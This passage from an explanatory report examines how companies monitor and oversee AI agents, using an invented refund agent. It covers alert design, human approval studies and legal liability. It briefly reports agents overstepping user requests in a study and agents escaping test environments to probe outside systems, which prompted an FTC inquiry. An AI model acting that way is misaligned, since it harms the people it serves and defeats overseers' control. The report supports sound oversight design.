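A day with no mistakes in the sample, or with two, therefore doesn't prove that the rate of mistakes has changed. At the usual rate, two or more turn up on about 26% of days. A change is much easier to detect over two weeks. In 1,400 cases, the reviewer would expect 14 mistakes at the usual rate and 28 if the rate had doubled. If the retailer investigates whenever the two-week count reaches 22, it will catch a doubling about nine times in ten and investigate needlessly in about 3% of two-week periods.

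Customer complaints are a poor substitute for monitoring. Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring software, found that builders of AI systems more often learned of a fault from a customer complaint (52%) than from automated detection. At the retailer, complaints might expose some of the 17 or so wrong refusals each day, but hardly any customers would report a refund they should not have received.

Random checks work badly for rare, expensive events. A single disastrous decision among 2,000 has only a 5% chance of being sampled. For the customer who claims €190 for each of 30 kettles, the sample would include at least one of the payments about 79% of the time, but each would look like an ordinary refund for a broken kettle. A simple alert that counts refunds per customer could flag the claims at the third refund.

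Alerts also catch problems faster than reviewing a sample does. If the agent malfunctioned and paid the maximum €200 on every request, a reviewer would easily spot the problem in the sample, but not until the next morning. If requests arrive evenly, each hour the agent handles about 83 and normally pays out about €4,200. An alert set at €8,000 an hour would go off after 40 of the €200 payments, or about half an hour. The daily ceiling of €130,000 that the signatory might demand would not stop the payments for nearly eight hours.

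But alerts can't replace the sample. An hourly total looks normal while the agent refuses 17 valid claims a day, and people can only set alerts for faults they have thought of. In *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, 37.3% of organisations tested agents in live use, while 52.4% tested them on prepared cases.

### Privacy, cost and too many alerts

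A complete audit trail is also a large store of personal data. Customers tell a refund agent where they live, when they will be home and sometimes details of an illness. IMDA warns that agents that share context with each other are more likely to write sensitive data into logs unintentionally. Monitoring can also turn into surveillance of employees. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi favour extensive monitoring, but think that staff should know about it and that it should cover only their interactions with AI.

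The retailer should still keep records, but this objection is a reason to design them carefully. It could keep customers' messages and photographs in a separate store that few people can open, and delete them on a fixed schedule. The permanent log would hold the case number, the tool calls, the permissions and a digital fingerprint of each message, which would reveal any later change to the stored copy. The retailer would be less able to reconstruct old cases after deleting the messages, so it should keep them until customers can no longer dispute the decision.

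Checking 100 cases at four minutes each takes nearly seven hours, about one person's working day. If that costs €250, finding a single €60 mistake does not justify the expense. The checks make more sense as insurance against a rise in the error rate, because a doubling would cost the retailer another €1,200 every day until somebody noticed. Once the rate has been stable for months, the retailer could check fewer cases and accept that it would take longer to notice a change.

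Alert overload is the hardest of these problems. If a fraud filter wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary requests, it would produce about 20 false alerts a day. If serious fraud occurred once every ten days, the duty manager would see some 200 false alerts for each real one and would soon start dismissing them unread. IMDA suggests sorting alerts by priority, so that minor ones wait for a scheduled review and serious ones pause the agent until a person has looked. It also suggests using agents to monitor other agents. This would leave people less to read, but a monitor built on the same model may make the same mistakes, and someone would have to check the monitor too. The retailer would do better to begin with a few alerts based on simple counts, such as money per hour, refunds per customer and rejected payments.

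### How to tell whether monitoring is adequate

A retailer can test its records by giving someone from outside the department 20 past decisions, chosen at random and including refusals, and asking them to reconstruct each one without help from the agent or the people who built it. The reviewer should be able to name the agent, its instructions, its permissions and any person who approved the action. If they can't do so for three of the 20, the retailer knows which fields to repair, which it couldn't learn from the number of dashboards or stored log entries.

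The retailer can check that the log is complete by comparing it with a record the agent doesn't control, such as the bank statement. Every refund on the statement should match one entry in the log. A refund without an entry means that the log is incomplete or that something else is using the agent's credentials.

Internal auditors can also plant faults, using test accounts and without warning the duty manager. If 30 planted faults all raise an alert that reaches a person in time, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the system catches at least nine in ten faults of that kind. The auditors should repeat the test after every major change and vary the faults, because a system can learn to catch the faults used in earlier tests and still miss others.

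Finally, the retailer should record how each real fault was first discovered. If customers or the bank keep finding faults before the duty manager or the reviewer does, the monitoring is inadequate, even if the logs are complete.

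## Who intervenes while the agent is working

Monitoring usually finds a wrong refund after the agent has paid it. To prevent the payment, a person has to see the request first and be able to refuse it. Regulators and many companies rely on such approval for an agent's riskiest actions, and 40% of the executives surveyed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* rated human oversight of high-impact decisions "highly critical". Critics say that people approve nearly everything, and that a weak human check can make a bad system look safe.

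### Levels of human involvement

IMDA describes four levels of involvement, which resemble the five that Feng and colleagues proposed.

| Level | What it would mean for refunds |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | A clerk approves every lookup, payment and email |
| Agent and human collaborate | The agent waits before each payment, and a clerk can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | The agent waits only before large payments |
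| Agent operates, human observes | The agent pays by itself, and someone may check afterwards |

The invented retailer's agent works at the last level for small refunds. Suppose it also recommends a decision on each of the 200 larger refund requests a day, and a clerk must approve each recommendation before it takes effect.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards takes less effort than supervising it as it runs, because a reviewer can check a sample. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents as they run, because checking outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors and no test can cover every possible sequence of actions. This is a good argument for watching an agent that can delete files, but a weaker one for watching an agent that handles refunds, since the retailer can still pay a wrongly refused refund the next day.

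### Which actions should wait for approval

IMDA recommends approval checkpoints for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in medicine or law, or doing anything that could make the organisation liable. It also recommends them for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments, and for atypical ones, such as opening a system outside the agent's job or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

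Taken literally, this list would stop the refund agent at almost every request, since its job is to make payments and send emails. The retailer therefore needs to set an amount above which a clerk must approve a refund. It can also treat some smaller refunds as atypical, such as a third payment to the same customer in a week. If no clerk is available, IMDA advises denying the action by default, so a large refund would wait in the queue.

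The Chinese technology company Tencent sets different approval rules for different actions in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use. The agent can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session. Permission to run a command can last for a whole project, but a suspicious variant of the command needs fresh approval. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. Neither company's case study reports how often people refuse approval.

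Rules that users write in advance for an AI agent may protect them less than expected. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of these unwanted actions. People who wrote rules in advance blocked only about 40%, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked. Yan added some participants to the second group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

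### What the person needs

A clerk asked to approve a €340 refund has to guess unless the request shows the order, the customer's message, any photograph and the rule that the agent applied. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the approval request did not let the user see what the command would do. A request to run a set-up script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

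A clearer display can help people find errors faster without making them more accurate overall. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record an agent shows its user so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve people who tested the design found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people who missed one with the old display. The sample was small, but the result is a reason not to judge a display by how much its users like it.

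The clerk also needs enough time. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. If a sale doubled the number of large requests to 400, a clerk who normally spends two minutes on each request would have only one minute for each.

Competence means being able to judge the action itself. IMDA gives the example of people who use an agent to write software but lack the expertise to tell whether the code is robust. X0PA trains recruiters to recognise typical failures, such as an agent misreading an unusual career path. The person intervening also needs the authority to overrule the agent, because a clerk who must first get permission from the head of customer service can only advise.

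Rejecting an agent's output should not take the person checking it more work than approving it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They let more errors through than the other half but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy differed little between the groups. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers had no consistent effect.

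If a clerk must give a written reason to refuse a refund but can approve it with one click, the retailer is encouraging approval. IMDA suggests asking for a written justification on high-risk actions whether the person approves or refuses, which removes that incentive. Clerks would be encouraged to approve again if a manager ranked them by requests closed per hour.

### How often people approve

The most detailed data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and so mainly concern programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

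Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but only some interruptions correct a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

Anthropic also studied nearly a million individual tool calls by its business customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% of all calls looked irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%), where people might have had most to contribute, than on the simplest ones (87%). The calls came from only one company's customers, Claude itself classified them, and Anthropic could not see any later review in a customer's own systems.

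Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejecting 39% of the plans it presented. People evidently do refuse when a request gives them a real choice, so one well-chosen checkpoint may be more useful than dozens of small ones. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

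Many people avoid permission requests. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed that they read permission requests carefully.

### Experiments on human review

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8%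 when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

A person who decides after seeing the AI's answer is not a fully independent check on it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below the baseline.

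People who review an agent's work can miss defects and still feel confident. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

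In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often the wrong kind. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task could not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed it immediately. Skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members.

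The most worrying result comes from Anthropic's August study, in which a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Still, a test with planted errors measures attention far more directly than an approval rate does.

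Anthropic's testers faced only one bad request in a session. Errors were much more common in the other experiments, at 12 of the 50 mammograms, seven of Yan's 18 actions and four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people probably check more carefully when they keep finding errors. At the retailer, one recommendation in 100 is wrong, so the clerk, who sees 200 a day, would come across about two errors daily.

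### When review does catch errors

Some of the same experiments show that review can work. Yan's participants blocked most of the unwanted actions while spending only about eight seconds on each request. About 79% refused to let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% stopped it from phoning the airport. In the study by Beck and colleagues, workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A refund clerk would presumably notice a wrong order number more often than a misapplied exception in the returns policy.

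Experts doing their own work may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four used experts on tasks that suited their jobs, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. However, wrong suggestions misled many of the radiologists, who were also experts.

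A randomised trial in real clinics also offers some reassuring evidence, which suggests that doctors did not just copy a chatbot's assessments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, statistical analysis could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's help from those of doctors who had not. However, the result would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, and it does not show what they would have done with bad advice.

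Workers' attitudes to AI and feedback on their results seem to affect how many errors they catch. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a failure, but only one of 11 when a successful task came in between. Just six people were in the second situation, so this evidence is only suggestive.

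### Responsibility without control

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that they fail in two ways. People mostly can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. Before an agency starts using an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

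The experiments support Green's doubts about untested oversight, but they don't show that people never catch mistakes. It is reasonable to apply Green's demand for evidence to companies too. If the retailer tells customers that "a member of our team reviews every large refund", it should know how many mistakes that person finds.

The reviewer can become what Elish (2019) calls a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system, despite having had little control over that system. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when the speed sensors iced over, and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually in conditions they had rarely practised. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than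 on the design that had left them so little practice.

Something similar could easily happen to the refund clerk. Suppose the agent recommends a €900 refund to a fraudster, and the clerk approves it after two minutes without access to the customer's earlier claims. The log shows the clerk's name beside "approved". To be fair to the clerk, it should also show what was on the screen, how many requests the clerk had handled that day and who had set the target. Elish argues from case histories, which show that operators can take the blame this way but not how often they do.

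### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 will legally require human oversight of high-risk systems, which do not include the refund agent. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies what the deployer must do. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

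The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to interrupt the system.

Awareness is a weak remedy, since Dissanayake and colleagues warned their participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and the participants still missed most of the hidden defects. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, so a company could provide the training, the screen and the override button without checking whether anyone uses them well.

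The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer caught half of the false matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch three quarters. But two people looking at the same AI suggestion may well make the same mistake.

### What an override rate can reveal

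IMDA recommends that organisations track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean that people are rubber-stamping them, although it may also mean that the agent is performing well.

A clerk who spends two minutes on each of 200 approvals a day needs 6 hours 40 minutes. If the agent is wrong once in 100 times, a perfect clerk would override only two of them. A clerk who approved all 200 unread would be right 99% of the time and could finish in a few minutes.

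Over 20 working days, the clerk sees 4,000 recommendations. Very different situations can produce the same number of overrides:

| Situation | Agent's error rate | Errors the clerk catches | Overrides | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, careless clerk | 1% | 10% | 4 | 36 |
| Excellent agent, perfect clerk | 0.1% | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| Ordinary agent, clerk who rejects 1% at random | 1% | 1% | 40 | about 40 |
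| Ordinary agent, perfect clerk | 1% | 100% | 40 | 0 |

The override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that the clerk catches and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that the clerk rejects. The override rate alone can't determine all three. Setting a target for overrides would make things worse, since the easiest way for a clerk to reach it is to reject recommendations at random.

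Response times, which IMDA also suggests tracking, help a little. A clerk who gets through 200 requests in an hour averages 18 seconds on each and can't have studied many photographs. But a clerk who takes longer isn't necessarily being careful. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they recognised the defect, whereas Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between time and accuracy.

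To measure *c* directly, the retailer can plant recommendations that it knows to be wrong, much as airport software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. Two planted cases a day would give the retailer 40 in 20 working days and take 80 minutes of the clerk's time. The careless clerk would catch about four and the perfect clerk all 40. With a sample this small, four catches could mean a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 23%, but even 23% is far below what a careful clerk would catch. The retailer can also estimate the agent's real error rate. If the clerk catches a tenth of the planted errors and overrides four genuine recommendations, the agent probably made about 40 mistakes.

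The planted cases have to be as hard as real ones. A clerk who catches every swapped digit may still miss a misapplied rule, as the workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues did. The payment tool must block a planted refund even if the clerk approves it. The retailer should also plant some correct recommendations that look odd, to measure *f*. Clerks should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. After a poor result, the manager should first look at the workload and the screen. If clerks expect punishment for every miss, they will refuse anything doubtful, and honest customers will be denied refunds they are owed.

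### When approval is worth its cost

A clerk's working day of this length costs the retailer about €250, so each of the 200 approvals costs €1.25. The retailer's average gain from each approval is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the clerk catches and by the average loss from an error. If the agent makes errors on 1% of large requests, and each error costs the retailer or the customer €300, a perfect clerk would save €3 per request, and a clerk must catch at least 42% of the errors to cover the cost. A clerk who caught 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, would save about 41 cents per request. For an average €60 refund, even a perfect clerk would save only 60 cents, so approving small refunds one by one would cost more than it saved.

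This calculation leaves out needless refusals. Yan's participants who had to approve every action blocked 5.9% of the actions the user had wanted. If the clerk rejected the same share of correct recommendations, about 12 requests a day would go wrong or be delayed, compared with the two the clerk was there to find. The clerk might well reject fewer, because errors are much rarer at the retailer than in Yan's study. But the calculation also leaves out rare disasters. Even an inattentive clerk would probably notice if the agent suddenly recommended paying every request in full.

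The retailer should also compare the clerk with an automatic check. In Anthropic's study, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. The retailer could also combine the two. Yan had an AI model screen the actions first, which cut the number of requests from 18 to ten, and people still blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions. A similar screen could give the refund clerk fewer requests and more time for each.

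A direct test would send half of the large requests to the clerk and let the agent, with an automatic check, decide the other half. A finance reviewer who did not know which group each request came from would then count the errors. If the clerk reduced the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the retailer would need about 4,700 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take about 47 working days and 620 hours of review. Planted cases combined with a random sample of the agent's recommendations would give a rougher answer for much less money.

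There is little of the necessary evidence for organisations in general. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on the subject either tests people on artificial tasks or is conceptual. A better study would follow employees whose job is to review an agent's work, and plant errors in that work at a realistic rate for several months. If experienced clerks still caught most of the errors at a rate of one in 100, the critics would be wrong about this kind of work. If the share they caught fell towards the 5% that Anthropic found late in its sessions, companies would do better to spend the money on tighter permissions and automatic checks.

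## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

Anyone who wants compensation for an AI agent's mistake will normally pursue a company. The agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so any claim must be against a person or organisation behind it. Some lawyers think that someone is nearly always liable under existing law. Others see gaps, especially where a claim depends on intent or where several companies' agents cause harm together.

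National laws vary, but the main routes look similar in many countries:

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Whom it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A binding promise, a breach and a loss | The company that made the promise |
| Negligent misrepresentation | A duty of care, a careless and misleading statement, reasonable reliance and a loss | The company that made the statement |
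| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, and harm that it caused | Any careless company in the chain |
| Product liability | A defect, and harm of a recognised kind that it caused | The manufacturer, including a software developer |
| Agency law | That one party acted for another, with real or apparent authority | The party that gave the authority, and sometimes the one that acted |
| Consumer protection | A misleading or unfair practice, usually without proof of intent | The business responsible for the practice |
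| Discrimination law | Worse treatment because of a protected trait, or a practice that hits a protected group harder without good reason | The employer or seller, and sometimes its software supplier |

### Contract and misrepresentation

A contract claim is the simplest route for most customers. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer, the customer must prove that the returns policy promised a refund, that the request met the policy's terms and that the retailer did not pay. The reason for the agent's mistake does not matter, because a company that breaks this kind of promise is normally liable however careful it was.

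Software can also make contracts on a company's behalf, and a court may then have to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had concluded at about 250 times the market price. The exchange argued that the trades were a mistake and that the other side had known it. Because software has no knowledge of its own, the court considered what the programmer had known and rejected the argument. That program followed fixed rules, but if the refund agent promised €600 for a €60 kettle, no programmer would have chosen that answer. A court might then care more about whether the customer had noticed the error.

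The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said they could not apply after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,640 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

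Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because in effect it made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. News reports often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it was Rivers's description of the argument. He found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, since customers need not check one part of a website against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which interest and fees raised to C$812.02. (Two slips in his arithmetic cost Moffatt C$20.)

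The ruling is a weak precedent. It comes from a small claims tribunal, and neither side had a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a note to other academics, the law professor Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. Still, it is hard to imagine a higher court accepting that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions.

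### Negligence and California's AB 316

Suppose a property company's agent controls a building's heating, and a bad decision by the agent causes a pipe to burst and flood the shop next door. The shop's owner has no contract with anyone involved but can sue for negligence. The careless party might be the property company if it ignored an alarm, the application developer if it set no temperature limits, or the model developer if it concealed a known fault.

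Proving negligence may be difficult. A company that tested, restricted and monitored its agent may have taken reasonable care even though the agent failed. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. That rules out claims for much of the harm an office agent is likely to do.

A company might also argue that the AI acted on its own and that no person was to blame. California has barred this defence since 1 January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm, under the section that Assembly Bill 316 added (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis for senators, *AB 316* (2025), said that no defendant was known to have succeeded with such a defence, but cited Air Canada's as an attempt.

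The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill. They feared that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence that someone else was at fault. Senators amended the text, and the law now lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

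AB 316 therefore changes less than its description suggests. The shop owner still has to prove carelessness, and the property company can still blame its software supplier. Foreseeability may leave the most room for argument. A company that can't plead that the AI acted alone may still plead that nobody could have predicted what it would do, and a court will have to decide how different those arguments are.

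### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product, whether it comes inside a device, on its own or as an online service. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The old rules still cover earlier products, though a substantial modification can bring one under the new rules.

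The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts may consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A developer can remain liable for defects that arise after the sale if it still controls the software, for example through updates.

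Proving a claim is often the main obstacle in AI cases, and the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

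But only certain claimants and losses qualify:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Claims by individuals, or by those who take over their rights, such as heirs | A company's claim for its own loss |
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Distress without a recognised condition |
| Damage to private property | Damage to the defective product itself, or to property used only for work |
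| Destroyed or corrupted private data | Data used for professional purposes |
| Financial loss that follows from covered damage | Purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy by itself |

The directive will help people whom AI injures, but it does not cover most of the mistakes that business agents make with money and records. If an agent on someone's phone deleted their family photographs, that person could claim the cost of restoring them. But the retailer could not use the directive if the refund agent deleted its customer records, and a customer could not use it if the agent wrongly refused them €60.

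Claims outside the directive depend mainly on national fault rules. The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025 for lack of agreement.

### Agency, discrimination and Mobley v. Workday

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal. A sales representative can bind an employer to a contract, and employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because it can't owe a principal any duties. Courts can often reach the same result by treating the software as a tool of the company that uses it. Agency law may be more useful against the company that supplies the software, as a US lawsuit about recruitment shows.

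Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software, and all of them turned him down. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Workday argued that it only sells software, but Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue. US discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the task of rejecting candidates to Workday. She dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated intentionally, but allowed his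 claim of disparate impact, the theory that an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group.

At the hearing, Lin asked about a supplier that deliberately screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without telling employers. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable unless the supplier could be, as the employer's agent. This is the best argument for extending liability beyond the deployer, because the party that knows about a fault may be the only one that can correct it.

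In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim against Workday. This step has a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), and more than 15,000 people joined. In June 2026 she allowed most of the claims under California law. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, she held that an employer's agent can be directly liable in California for its own discrimination, even if the employer would not be.

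On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group and to refuse to certify wider classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which is based on the court filings, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000, that each employer configures the tools differently, and that recruiters make the decisions. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

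The comparison proves little, because any unsuccessful applicant experiences rejection and silence. A useful comparison would test whether older applicants failed more often where the features were on. Workday has a stronger point about proof, because applicants usually can't tell whether software scored them, and even a good legal theory may fail without records that show it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

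In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson said that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". If a court accepted this defence, applicants would have a clearer case against the employers.

Discrimination law can apply to refunds too. EU law prohibits discrimination by ethnic origin in the sale of goods and services, including through apparently neutral practices. If the retailer's agent refused far more valid claims in French than in English, customers might argue that language was a proxy for ethnic origin. They would need the refusal rates for valid claims in both languages, and only the retailer has that data.

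### Consumer protection and the FTC

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a customer to sue. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Neither test requires intent. A retailer that advertised easy refunds while its agent refused thousands of valid claims could face both charges. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but many states have similar laws that let them sue.

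Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, argued at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that existing law applies to the companies behind agents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do. He criticised language that presents agents as people, because such language can shield companies from liability. He also said "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will in practice need detailed logs to defend themselves, although the FTC has made no rule requiring them.

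In 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews. He objected to punishing a developer for how others might misuse a general-purpose tool, and under his leadership the FTC later cancelled the order. His two positions are compatible if he distinguishes harm that a company's own agent has done from harm that a customer might do with a tool. That distinction is less clear for a platform company whose customers configure the agents.

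The FTC is now testing how far its powers extend. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, after incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and probed or broke into outside systems. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation concerns AI developers and has produced no findings yet, so it offers little guidance to a retailer that rents an agent.

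### Refinement or gaps

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) makes the fullest case for adjusting tort law rather than replacing it. He asks which rule would give each party the right incentive to prevent harm. In one of his examples, a doctor relies on an AI agent and a patient is harmed. The patient may not know that AI was involved and can't reduce the risk, so making the patient bear the loss would not help prevent harm. Herbosch would therefore let the patient claim against both the developer and the doctor.

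He would divide the loss between the developer and the deployer according to what the developer disclosed. The more a deployer knows about an agent's limits, the more care the law should expect from it. This gives developers a reason to explain their products. For very complex systems, such as self-driving cars, he favours strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the developer and a more flexible standard for deployers. He accepts that full liability might discourage systems that benefit people who don't pay for them, and suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the cost.

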